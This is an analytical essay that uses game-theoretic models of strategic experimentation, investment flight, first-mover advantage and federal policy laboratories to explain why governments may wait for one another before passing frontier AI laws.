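A single trial rarely shows whether a policy works. Economists study repeated trials with a two-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may be better or worse. Trying the risky option may lower the player's payoff now, but it provides information for later choices.

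Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, gave this problem to several players who can see one another's results. Since everyone can use the information from a trial, each player has a reason to leave the trials to others. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing force, which they called the encouragement effect. If others will experiment more in the future, a player may experiment more today to bring the others' discoveries forward.

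*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) presents a simpler version, with health authorities in different jurisdictions as an example. Each authority decides what share of its patients should receive a new drug. If the drug is good, successes arrive at random, and the first one proves to all the authorities that it is good. A bad drug never produces a success, so every year without one makes all the authorities more pessimistic.

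Their formulas show how severe free-riding can be. Suppose the safe policy is worth 1 a year and the new one is worth 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A good policy takes one jurisdiction five years on average to produce a success, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. If the new policy is at first equally likely to be good or bad, a jurisdiction on its own would try it for 5.5 years without success and give up when the probability that it is good had fallen to 25 percent. Ten jurisdictions that cooperated would continue until the probability had fallen to 4.5 percent. This takes 15.2 years of trials in total, which they could finish in about a year and a half by sharing the work. But if each of the ten follows its own interest, in the symmetric equilibrium they carry out only 5.5 years of trials between them, the same as one alone.

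This model also has asymmetric equilibria, which are better than the symmetric one. At any moment, some players experiment while others watch. If they switch roles only a limited number of times, they still do no more than 5.5 years of trials in total, but they finish sooner than in the symmetric equilibrium, and the more evenly they share the trials, the sooner they finish. In the two-player version, the players must swap roles at least once, so one player cannot do all the lone experimenting. The earlier model of AI laws allowed a permanent leader only because one trial settled the question. If governments need a long series of trials, staggered experimentation may depend on their taking turns.

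### Encouragement, threats and secrecy

Keller and colleagues explain why their model has no encouragement effect. A pioneer is encouraged only if its trial makes others more likely to experiment and it can still learn from what they do. In their model, a pioneer's trial can prompt others to experiment only if it succeeds, and a success leaves nothing more to learn. The same is true of the earlier model of AI laws. Real laws leave more room for encouragement, because a first law seldom settles every question. A government that introduced incident reporting might prompt others to try different reporting deadlines, and could then amend its own rule based on their experience.

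Threats can also reduce free-riding. Both of these bandit models assume that players respond only to the current evidence about the risky option, not to how others have behaved. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) drops that assumption. Its players can agree to experiment on the understanding that if one stops, the rest will too. A player who stopped in order to free-ride would then have no experiments left to learn from.

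Whether a threat to stop experimenting works depends on how news arrives. If the evidence moves up and down in small steps, the threat is believable because a little good news does not make the policy attractive enough for anyone to continue alone. The players can then experiment as much as is best for the group. If one success proves that the policy works, the threat is not believable because everyone will want to adopt the policy regardless of who helped to test it. People may not use such threats even when they could. Hörner and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which the participants took turns instead of playing the most efficient equilibrium.

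Governments would find these threats difficult to carry out when the experiment is a law, because they would have to repeal or suspend it. A threat to close a pilot scheme or stop sharing test results would be easier to believe.

All the bandit models above assume that everyone can see the results. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who take turns and see each other's choices but not the outcomes. Testing new policies is one of the paper's examples. A player who keeps using the risky option may have had a success or may still be looking for one. The other player therefore stays more hopeful than if it could see every failure, and experiments for longer. A player may also continue after a failure to keep the other one experimenting.

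As a result, the players never experiment less than they would with public results. The later version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), limits how many trials the players can make in equilibria where nobody chooses at random. If every trial fails, the total is at most two below the number that would be best for the players together, and at most twice that number. If seven would be best, they make between five and fourteen. Such equilibria do not always exist, however, and often don't when the players are very patient.

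AI laws fall somewhere between these cases because their text is public but some evidence about their effects may stay confidential. That could give governments less reason to wait, since they would learn less from watching others. But in the model, secrecy encourages experiments only because a player who continues might have succeeded. A government may keep an AI law for five years because it lacks the votes to repeal it, so the law's survival gives neighbouring governments only weak evidence that it works.

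## How do investment flight and the benefits of leading change the game?

The model so far leaves out investment flight and the benefits of leading. Even a small loss from flight can keep every government in a waiting game from ever passing a law. A large enough gain from leading turns the game into a race to regulate first.

### The cost of acting alone

Let *F* be the total loss a government suffers by having the rule when nobody else does. A government that acts alone loses *F*, but neither government does if both act in the same year, because firms then have less to gain by leaving. A follower never loses *F*. The rest of the example is unchanged, so the rule still has a 60 percent chance of working, leading is worth 2 before subtracting *F*, and following is worth 5.4.

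If *r* is again the chance that the other government acts this year, acting is worth V − (1 − r)F. Each government is indifferent between acting and waiting when

V − (1 − r)F = r × dpB + (1 − r) × d[V − (1 − r)F]

With *F* = 1, *r* falls from 5.6 percent to 2.3 percent, and the mean delay before the first law rises from about 8 years to about 21. This small cost has a large effect because it halves a leader's expected gain, so a government loses only about half as much as before by waiting a year. The advantage of following over leading also grows, from 3.4 to 4.4. When *F* reaches 2, which is only a fifth of what the rule brings if it works, leading is worth nothing and neither government ever goes first.

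The two governments together get 7.4 − *F* if one acts and the other follows, and 4 if both act at once. Their combined payoff is therefore highest when one goes first, as long as *F* is below 3.4. With *F* = 3, the leader would lose 1 and the follower would gain 5.4. The follower could compensate the leader for its loss and still be well ahead, but nothing in the game requires it to.

Above 3.4, the governments would do best to act together and avoid *F*. But acting together is not an equilibrium, because a government that is sure the other will act this year gets 2 by joining in and 5.4 by waiting for the results. A joint promise to regulate is therefore hard to keep, even when both governments want the rule and acting together would remove the risk of flight.

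### The gain from leading

Now let *A* be what a government gains by setting the template, and suppose it gets *A* only if it acts before the other. Leading is then worth 2 + *A* − *F*, which is more than the 5.4 from following once *A* − *F* exceeds 3.4. In general, that threshold is

(1 − p)L − (1 − d)pB

The first part is 4, the expected loss from failure that a follower avoids. The second is 0.6, the amount the follower gives up by adopting a year late.

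| *A* − *F* | Mean delay before the first law, two governments |
|---|---|
| −2 or less | No law is ever passed |
| −1.5 | 47 years |
| −1 | 21 years |
| 0 | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 year |
| More than 3.4 | Each government would rather lead than follow |

In the last row, the waiting game becomes a preemption race. An early law is good for both governments in this example, although they waste effort if both act at once. The race does more harm when there is a reason to wait. Suppose research due next year will show whether the rule works, even if nobody adopts it. If both governments wait for the research, each expects 5.4, for a total of 10.8. But with *A* = 5 and no flight, a government that leads today expects 7. Not counting *A*, the total falls to 7.4 if one government leads and to 4 if both do.

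A large enough prize for leading can even make governments compete to pass a rule that will probably fail. If the rule has a 40 percent chance of success, a prize of *A* = 6 raises the value of leading from −2 to 4, more than the 3.6 from following.

### Firms that face both forces

Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) studied this combination among firms in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*. In their model, two firms can each invest in a project that may be good or bad. The first to invest wins a larger share of the market, but its investment also shows the other firm whether the project is good. The firms wait for each other if the information is worth more than the larger share, and race if it is worth less.

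One of their examples shows how the first situation can turn into the second. A good project brings 13.3 to the leader and 13 to the follower, a bad one brings nothing, and investing costs 2. The firms start out thinking the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and they receive occasional public reports that are right 70 percent of the time. After one favourable report, they are 70 percent confident that the project is good, and each invests with a probability of about 45 percent. After two, each invests with a probability of about 76 percent. Once their confidence passes 87 percent, both want to lead, because they have so little left to learn from each other that the leader's extra 0.3 outweighs it.

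The same can happen with AI laws. If the chance that the rule works rises from 60 to 80 percent, the threshold for a race falls from 3.4 to 1.2. Evidence in favour of a rule could therefore end a long wait abruptly. In the model of Thijssen and colleagues, both firms may also invest at the same moment, and if the project is bad, both lose their money.

Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, studied the opposite case, in which it is better to follow than to lead. The first firm to enter a new market pays 1 and the second pays 0.5, because it can copy what worked. They then share the market equally. Both firms wait until the market is twice as large as it would need to be for two cooperating firms to enter, and even then each enters only with some probability. In the main example, this delay costs them 38.5 percent of the industry's potential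 value while the market is small, and 26 percent when it becomes large enough for the first entry.

Agreeing on a leader only partly solves the problem for competing firms, because the leader still waits until the market has doubled, since its rival will immediately take half the customers. In the model of AI laws, by contrast, an agreed leader acts at once, but only because its follower takes nothing from it. If a follower could replace the leader's law as the template, for instance with a lighter version that AI firms prefer, an agreed leader might hesitate too.

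The two forces can also dominate at different times. In *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022), each firm privately investigates a market, and entering it reveals that the firm has found no bad news. Early on, entry reveals little, so the rival holds back and the first firm has the market to itself for a while, which may be reason enough to rush in. Later, entry follows a longer investigation and is so convincing that the rival enters immediately afterwards, so each firm would rather let the other go first. Between these two phases, neither firm enters.

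The first entry tends to be too early in the first phase and too late in the second. A long gap between the two entries therefore suggests that the first came too early, while a short gap suggests that it came too late. If laws behave similarly, rapid copying could be a sign that the first law came too late. Chen and colleagues also found that an advantage that lasts after the rival enters, such as loyal customers, can make the outcome more efficient because it rewards the firm that provides the information.

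Choi and colleagues find both distortions in their model of AI firms. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, the firms may race to release it too early. At a higher risk, they hold back too much, each hoping to learn from the other's release. At an even higher risk, neither releases it early, which maximises their joint profit. AI firms could therefore be racing to release their models while governments wait for one another to regulate them.

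### The Brussels effect as a prize

One source of *A* is the Brussels effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012). In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she gives five conditions for it. A jurisdiction needs a consumer market too valuable for global firms to give up, regulators with the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, firms must prefer to behave the same way everywhere rather than make a separate version for each market.

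Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when firms comply with a rule worldwide, and the de jure effect when other governments copy the rule. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because firms that already comply sometimes lobby their own governments for a similar law. Besides raising *A*, the Brussels effect reduces *F*, because a firm that applies the rule everywhere gains little by leaving.

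If firms apply an EU rule worldwide, people in other countries get some of its protection without a law of their own, so their governments may have less to gain by passing one. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) emphasises the opposite effect, that copying the rule becomes cheaper once firms comply with it.

Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act passed, expected both effects for parts of it. Their case depended heavily on the cost of making two versions of a product. Some AI systems would require "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early on and then maintains two systems. They thought worldwide compliance was particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They also thought it was possible for general-purpose models, because developers might want products built on their models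 to meet EU rules by default.

However, some things, such as the release date, are much easier to vary between markets than a model's design. In ProMarket, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because governments now treat AI as a matter of national power.

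The evidence so far is mixed. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. But the act applies to foreign firms that sell in the EU, so they would have reason to cite it even if they changed nothing elsewhere. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that few governments have copied the law. It names Peru as the main exception and says Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

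Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the act is more likely to become one approach among several. Regulators facing an uncertain technology would watch one another's results and copy selectively. The EU would learn from others as well as teach them. Crum argues that the act suits this role because many of its provisions are procedural and open-ended. If Crum is right, *A* is small and following is valuable, which favours a waiting game.

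But governments have to act on what they expect *A* to be. European lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Players in a preemption race would behave this way even if *A* later turned out to be small.

### What can leave

A jurisdiction that regulates alone can lose several things, and they do not all move for the same reasons.

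A firm can move its headquarters while much of its staff stays put. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British technology organisation, in which 43 percent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The figure does not measure the effect of regulation alone, because Tech Nation also pointed to shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies. It also includes founders who were considering a move but may never do so.

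A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a country that loses a data centre may keep access to the product. In a submission to the British government on AI and copyright, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI wrote that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Infrastructure cost is on that list alongside the legal factors, so cheap electricity may keep a data centre in a country with strict rules, or draw it away from one with lax rules.

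Venture capital can leave without any firm moving, because investors can fund a start-up somewhere else. A government would find this loss hard to see, since part of it is companies that nobody founded.

A firm may withdraw a model from a market, or launch it there months late, without moving any offices or data centres. The main loss then falls on users, including local businesses that would have built on the model. Unlike a data centre built elsewhere, a delayed product can still arrive once the firm has complied or the rule has changed.

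What a rule applies to determines which of these losses a government should expect. If a licence covers only training within its borders, a developer can avoid it by training abroad, much as cryptocurrency miners moved their machines after China banned mining. A rule that applies to sales gives firms less reason to move. The Brussels Times points out that the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places an AI product on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply to serve French customers.

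A firm could stop serving a market even though, as Bradford rightly says, consumers cannot easily leave it. ProMarket gives the example of Google and Meta, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. A firm that leaves loses its sales there, so its threat to withdraw is more believable when the market is small or the rule is expensive to follow.

Some of *F* comes from foreign governments rather than firms. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, when the European Commission proposed to pause parts of the AI Act, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that this did not go far enough. He said that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. A rule that applies to sales offers no protection against this pressure, and may provoke more of it because it reaches foreign firms.

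### How large is the threat?

Companies and their associations argue that flight is a serious risk. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing a location for its lighter rules, will push AI development towards countries with little oversight. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* says that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies the EU's approach to digital markets. The reasoning is plausible. Compliance takes money from development, reviews delay products in a fast-moving market, and both weigh most heavily on start-ups.

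Abiri thinks the threat of investment flight is overstated, and that good rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Britain's financial "sandbox", in which new firms test products under a regulator's supervision, cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also draws on Bradford's later work to argue that Europe lags behind the United States in technology mainly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

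Another of Abiri's examples is China, which has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Yet on one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A country that loses a few months to a safety review might therefore be able to catch up.

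This evidence counts against the claim that any rule drives an industry away, but it does not show that *F* is small for a frontier AI law. The firms that completed the British sandbox may already have been stronger than their peers, and the scheme helped them through an existing approval process instead of adding a new one. Chinese developers have a huge home market with less competition from American firms, which makes leaving less attractive. Europe's other problems may explain most of its lag, but a new rule could still add to it. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

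The industry's evidence is no better, since it consists largely of predictions and stated intentions from companies that would bear the cost of a rule. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but it stayed. Economists' measurements of how the EU's privacy law affected investment are more informative, though that law covers far more firms than a frontier AI law would.

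Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that governments should be careful with such warnings because companies can play one jurisdiction off against another. Companies sometimes also achieve regulatory capture, in which rules serve business instead of the public. For example, they write that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing EU law. In the model, a company whose threat convinced both governments that *F* was 1 when it was really 0 would delay the first law by about 13 years on average.

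Another government can also make companies' threat to leave more credible. ProMarket describes the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move their operations to the United States. Such an invitation would raise *F* for every other government considering a rule. Matching other countries' rules reduces this kind of arbitrage, while diverging from them forces firms to build different products for different markets. *AI regulation* predicts that this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, although national rivalry will hinder them.

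Governments that wait have no good way to check a warning that firms will leave. If two governments both believe that *F* is 2 when it is really 0, neither passes a law, so they don't find out that the firms would have stayed.

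## Who moves first when governments differ, and do they try useful rules?

Two identical governments can wait eight years on average because they have no way to settle which goes first, but a difference between them can end the wait at once. Suppose the rule still has a 60 percent chance of working, but government A's industry cannot leave, while government B would lose 3 to investment flight if it acted alone. B would then lose 1 on average by leading, so it never leads. A can work this out and has nothing to gain by waiting for B, so it acts today, and B copies the rule next year if it works. The delay falls from eight years to none when only one government is exposed to flight, but if both were exposed, neither would pass the law.

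### The natural leader

The effect of smaller differences depends on what governments expect of each other. In the original example, a government prefers to wait only if it thinks the other is more than 5.6 percent likely to act this year. The table changes one feature of that government at a time.

| What is different about the government | Chance of the other acting above which it prefers to wait |
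|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% |
| More harm to prevent: a working rule is worth 12, not 10 | 8.9% |
| A bigger market: setting the template is worth 1 | 10.4% |
| Better evidence: it knows the rule has a 70% chance of working | 14.8% |
| A more mobile industry: acting alone costs 1 | 2.3% |

Suppose A has more harm to prevent, B is the ordinary government in the first row, and each puts the other's chance of acting at 7 percent. A then acts and B waits. The same happens whenever both governments share an estimate between 5.6 and 8.9 percent, and no shared estimate makes B act while A waits. The natural leader is therefore a government with more to lose from harm, a bigger market, better evidence or a less mobile industry. The EU fits this description well because it has a huge market and few frontier developers of its own to lose.

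The model also has an opposite equilibrium, in which A, the government with more at stake, acts less often than B. Both governments choose at random, and each one's probability of acting must leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting. Because A is keener to act, B must act with a probability of 8.9 percent to keep A indifferent, while A acts with a probability of only 5.6 percent. Two governments that know how they differ seem unlikely to behave like this, but a similar effect appears when they differ in what they privately know.

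### Why the well informed may hang back

*Who goes first?* (Wagner 2018) opens with Werner Forssmann, a young German doctor who in 1929 secretly pushed a thin tube along a vein into his own heart. Others had tested the method on animals decades earlier, but most doctors thought it would kill a person, and someone had to try it to find out. In Wagner's model, several investors have private evidence about the same kind of project, and each decides how long to wait. Once one of them invests, they all learn whether the project is good.

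When some investors know much more than others, two outcomes are plausible. In one, an investor is so well informed that its failure to invest would discourage even its most hopeful rival. It invests at once if its evidence is favourable. If it does not invest, the others take this as bad news and never invest.

In the other outcome, investors delay, and a poorly informed investor is the most likely to go first. A well-informed investor may have very good news, and would then keep waiting only if someone else were quite likely to act soon. In equilibrium, the poorly informed therefore act at a higher rate. Each month they do nothing also reveals more about their evidence than about anyone else's, so the gap in knowledge widens. A poorly informed investor that was hopeful enough at the start eventually invests for certain, even in a bad project, and bears most of the cost. When investors know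 similar amounts, they can instead all gradually lose hope and invest too little.

A government whose own institute tests unreleased AI models might act like the well-informed investor. If everyone believes it has the best evidence, its failure to legislate could discourage other countries from legislating, even if its real reason was to protect its companies. If no government is clearly better informed than the rest, the first law may come from a legislature that knows fairly little.

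### When the less vulnerable country leads

The government with more to lose from harm may still move second. *Endogenous Timing in Strategic Environmental Policymaking* (Hattori and Kitamura, 2011) models two countries, each with one polluting firm that sells the same product on a world market. The governments say whether they want to set their emission taxes early or late, then set them, and then the firms decide how much to produce. When pollution harms one country much more than the other, the less vulnerable country sets its tax first in the only equilibrium.

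The two countries respond to each other's taxes in opposite ways. When one raises its tax, some production moves to the other. A country that suffers little from pollution welcomes this and cuts its own tax to win more sales, while a country that suffers badly raises its tax to keep the pollution out. If the less vulnerable country leads, it can set a higher tax than it otherwise would, knowing the other will raise its own in response, and both end up better off. If the more vulnerable country led, it would keep its tax low to coax the other into a higher one. The less vulnerable country would be worse off, so it insists on going first.

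The leader's policy may still be weak. Suppose nobody would pay more than 100 for the product, pollution stays within borders, and it does four times as much damage per unit squared in one country as in the other (0.8 against 0.2 in the model). If the governments chose at the same time, the less vulnerable country would subsidise production by 13.4 per unit and the other would tax it by 7.2. When the less vulnerable country leads, its subsidy drops to 10, which still encourages pollution, and the other's tax rises to 7.5.

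In this model, neither government learns from the other or cares about its own consumers. The result is a warning about cases where governments compete for sales. When governments mainly want to learn from each other, the more vulnerable one still has less reason to wait.

### Lessons that only partly transfer

The core model assumed that a rule that works in one place works everywhere. Now let *s*, the transferability of one government's experience to another, fall below 1. If the experience does not transfer, the second government has learned nothing and must decide as if it were alone. Someone who waits a year now gets useful news with a chance of *r* × *s* instead of *r*. For waiting to be as good as acting, the other government must act more often:

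r = (1 − d)V / [s × d(1 − p)L]

This is the earlier value divided by *s*. With *s* = 0.5, each government's yearly chance of acting doubles from 5.6 to 11.1 percent.

| Transferability *s* | Mean delay before the first law, two governments | Joint gain if both leave it to chance | Joint gain if one leads at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 years | 4 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 years | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 years | 4 | 5.6 |
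| 0.25 | 1.5 years | 4 | 4.7 |

When governments can learn less from each other's rules, they wait less, because waiting teaches them less. They end up no better off, since the lost learning cancels out the benefit of the shorter delay. If they have already agreed on who goes first, learning less only leaves them worse off. Strumpf found the same effect on experiments, with each region more tempted to leave the trial to its neighbour when results in the two regions are more alike.

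Transferability can also differ between governments. A government in a very unusual country learns little from others, which gives it a reason to go first. But because the country is unusual, its law may teach the others little too.

### Rules that neighbours will not want to copy

How much other governments learn from a first law also depends on which rule the first government tries. In most models of learning between governments, the only choice is whether to test a given rule. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) lets governments choose the type of rule as well. The working paper became a journal article in 2015.

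Their model has two districts, which could be states or countries, and three stages. First, each district picks a type of rule, represented as a point on a line. For AI, the line might run from light disclosure to strict licensing. Second, each decides whether to pay for an experiment that may make its rule work better. Third, both see the results, and each either keeps its own rule or adopts the other's. A successful experiment adds 1 to the value of the rule for any district that uses it. Each district has an ideal point on the line and loses more the further its final rule is from that point.

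Suppose an experiment costs 0.25 and has a one in three chance of success, as in Callander and Harstad's example. Suppose also that the districts' ideal points are 0.3 apart, and that each district's loss from a rule is the square of the rule's distance from its ideal point.

For the best joint result, each district would experiment with a rule slightly closer to the other's taste than its own ideal. This would leave a district slightly worse off whenever it used its own rule, but would help its neighbour more whenever the neighbour copied it, because a district's loss grows with the square of the rule's distance from its ideal. The districts should not move all the way to the middle, because copying is useful only when one experiment succeeds and the other fails. In the example, each should move by two-ninths of the gap between their ideals, which leaves their rules 0.17 apart.

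Left to themselves, the districts choose rules that are further apart than the ones they prefer. If the rules were close together, each district would rather skip its own experiment and copy the other's. Each therefore picks a rule its neighbour dislikes just enough to run its own trial. The stricter-minded district adopts a stricter rule than it wants, and the other adopts a laxer one. Their rules end up 0.83 apart, almost three times the distance between their favourite rules. Both would gain if each tried its favourite rule, but then neither could count on the other to experiment.

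This is why some difference between the districts helps. When their ideal points are 0.5 apart, copying is already unattractive enough that both experiment with their favourite rules, and each gains 0.25 on average. Identical districts gain only 0.21 on average, because one experiments and the other watches. Districts 0.3 apart gain just 0.18 each, because they distort their rules to prevent copying. Beyond 0.5, the gain falls again because the districts have less use for each other's successes. If experiments were more expensive, the most similar districts could do best.

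Imperfect transferability can help for the same reason. In the example with ideal points 0.3 apart, the best outcome occurs when a copied success delivers 84 percent of its original value. Each district then has enough reason to experiment without distorting its choice of rule, and the average gain rises from 0.18 to 0.25. In the core model, lower transferability never made anyone better off, because governments there could not choose which rule to try and so had no choice to distort.

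It would be hard to tell when legislators write a law to discourage copying, because it would look much like a law written by people who disagree with their neighbours. New York did the opposite when it decided to bring its frontier AI law closer to California's. Callander and Harstad's basic model does not predict that, but an extension in which districts benefit from having the same rule might explain it. Districts with very different tastes may then move towards each other to make copying possible. A common rule for developers that operate in both states could provide such a benefit.

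### A contest to supply the common rule

Callander and Harstad then add a central government that acts only at the third stage, when it imposes one of the two local rules on both districts. If only one experiment has succeeded, it picks that rule. If both have succeeded or both have failed, it picks the rule closer to the national median voter, whose position nobody knows in advance. The districts now compete, and the loser has to live under the winner's rule. The table compares the outcomes for districts with ideal points 0.3 apart.

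| | Distance between the two rules | Average gain per district |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both districts | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each district decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| A centre later imposes one rule | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Once the experiments are over, imposing one rule is wasteful, because each district could have chosen the better rule for itself. But expecting a single rule changes what districts do beforehand. A district that skips its experiment risks having its neighbour's failed rule forced on it, so it has more reason to run one. Its neighbour then has less need to pick a rule that nobody would copy.

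The contest improves on local choice only if each experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed and the districts are not too different. When success is likely, a district may succeed and still lose its rule to an equally successful neighbour, which discourages it from trying. The rule in the core model has a 60 percent chance of working, which is too high for a contest to help. More districts make the condition harder to meet. With fifty states, the contest could help only if each experiment had less than a 2 percent chance of success.

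Callander and Harstad call the central government in their model "clumsy". It must choose one of the districts' rules and impose it on all of them. It cannot order experiments or write its own rule, and districts cannot opt out. A capable, well-meaning central government could tell districts what to try. These assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI. A national law that adopted one state's AI rules would reward that state, but a law that cancelled state AI laws without adopting any of them would reward none. Countries have no government above them, so the more likely danger is that they try rules of little use to each other.

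### Brandeis's laboratory

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". This has become the standard argument for letting states make their own laws. Callander and Harstad object that the rest of the country may not benefit from such an experiment. Brandeis did not say why a state would volunteer, or why it would choose an experiment whose results others could use.

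Politicians have electoral reasons to avoid trying new policies. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) began the formal study of this problem. In its model, as Strumpf describes it, politicians gain when their policies do better than their neighbours'. A success that the neighbours soon copy therefore brings only a brief advantage, while a failure may cost the next election. Strumpf found that ambition for higher office can either encourage or reduce experiments, depending on how the election works. This qualifies the common argument that ambition solves the problem because a governor who wants higher office needs a record of new ideas.

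*Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) considers voters who judge politicians by results. Suppose a governor has a 60 percent chance of re-election if nothing changes, and a new policy has a 50 percent chance of success but would ruin the governor's chances if it failed. The governor will not try it, however much its success would be worth to other states. Politicians who are likely to lose anyway have less reason to be careful, so they may be the ones who try new policies.

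A central government can run local trials too. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that found well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years and raised the concern that the country might run out of places to test. In their main model, three districts have two periods to test a policy and use what they learn. Suppose a successful policy is worth 1 per period and a failed experiment loses 2. A district deciding for itself will experiment only if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. If the results transfer perfectly, an experiment in one district is worthwhile for all three together once the chance reaches 33 percent, so local governments experiment too little when the chance is between those figures.

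A central government makes the opposite mistake and experiments too much. A candidate for national office needs only two of the three districts, and can win them by promising to test the policy in the third. Voters in those two districts learn from the test without bearing its risk. Competition between candidates therefore produces experiments even when the chance of success is below 33 percent, with the voters outside the winning coalition as "guinea pigs". This concern applies more to AI in schools or hospitals than to rules on how developers train their models, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily follow a training rule in only one district.

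Strumpf assumes instead that a central government must use the same policy everywhere. This allows a better argument for Brandeis's laboratory. When there are several new policies to test, a local government may learn more by trying a different one from its neighbour, so wanting to use each other's results can produce variety. Cai and Treisman found that local governments may all choose the same policy if it looks clearly more promising than the rest. Local variety is therefore most likely when nobody knows which kind of rule is best, which is still roughly the case for frontier AI.

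The "without risk" part of Brandeis's claim can also fail. If a state relaxes its pollution rules to attract business, the smoke may drift into neighboring states. In Cai and Treisman's model, local governments ignore that harm, however large, so they can run too many experiments of this kind. A state that exempted AI developers from safety rules could also spread risk beyond its borders, because people elsewhere would use the models.

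Cai and Treisman also question whether federal countries have been quick to innovate. Of the 30 countries in the OECD when they wrote, the United States was the 23rd to pass national legislation on old-age pensions, disability benefits or benefits for surviving dependants. Even counting the first state laws, it came only about 18th. In Canada, the usual example of success is Saskatchewan, whose hospital insurance in the late 1940s prepared the way for a national scheme in 1957. But the federal government had tried to introduce health insurance during the Depression, and a constitutional tribunal ruled that it was a provincial matter. It tried again in 1945 and could not get the provinces to agree. The experiment came from a province partly because the provinces had blocked the federal government. A national law can therefore follow a local one even when local freedom did not speed up reform.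 The comparison does not show that federalism slowed the two countries down, because many other things could explain why they were late.

### Why some governments go first anyway

Some local governments act early, even on problems they cannot solve alone. In *Explaining the Schwarzenegger Phenomenon*, named after California's governor at the time, Urpelainen (2009) asks why American states and cities adopted ambitious climate policies while the national government did little. In the model, local politicians know better than the national government how popular such a policy would be with their voters. The national government sets a weak rule, and politicians who know their voters want more go beyond it, despite the temptation to free-ride.

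Local governments that act first reveal what they know about local support. They would prefer to keep this from the national government, but they value the short-term political gain more. The national government may then tighten its own rule, sometimes even after learning that local support is probably weaker than it had expected. Congress could likewise learn something about voters from an early state AI law before anyone knows whether the law works.

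Companies can also make a government more willing to lead. Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* models firms that voluntarily reduce their environmental harm to bring about regulation. They profit because the new rule makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. The regulator gains a better estimate of compliance costs and some assurance that the firms will keep producing, so it worries less about losing investment. For similar reasons, a large AI developer that already publishes safety reports might welcome a law requiring them. That would make its home state more willing to act, but the resulting rule might suit the developer better than the public.

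## What evidence would show that governments are waiting for one another?

A government without a frontier AI law may be waiting for another government to go first. It may also be deadlocked or think such a law is a bad idea, and these can look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires predictions that follow from one explanation but not the others.

If governments are waiting for one another, we would expect the first law to come late even though officials agree it is worthwhile. We would also expect officials to cite other governments' inaction as a reason for their own. Once the first law has clearly worked, several more should follow quickly. The table compares these predictions with those of staggered experimentation and five rival explanations.

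| Explanation | Before the first law | After the first law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic delay | A long gap, though officials agree that a rule is worthwhile and cite others' inaction | Several laws soon after the first clear success | The gap is just as long where acting alone costs little and teaches others little |
| Staggered experimentation | A short gap, with early movers that outsiders can identify | Followers copy successes and drop failures | Followers act before there are results, or copy failures too |
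| Common shock | Little interest until an accident or scandal | Many laws at once, even in places that ignore each other | Laws follow foreign results, not the shock |
| Imitation without learning | No particular gap | Quick copies of prominent governments' laws, mistakes included | Followers wait for results and amend the text |
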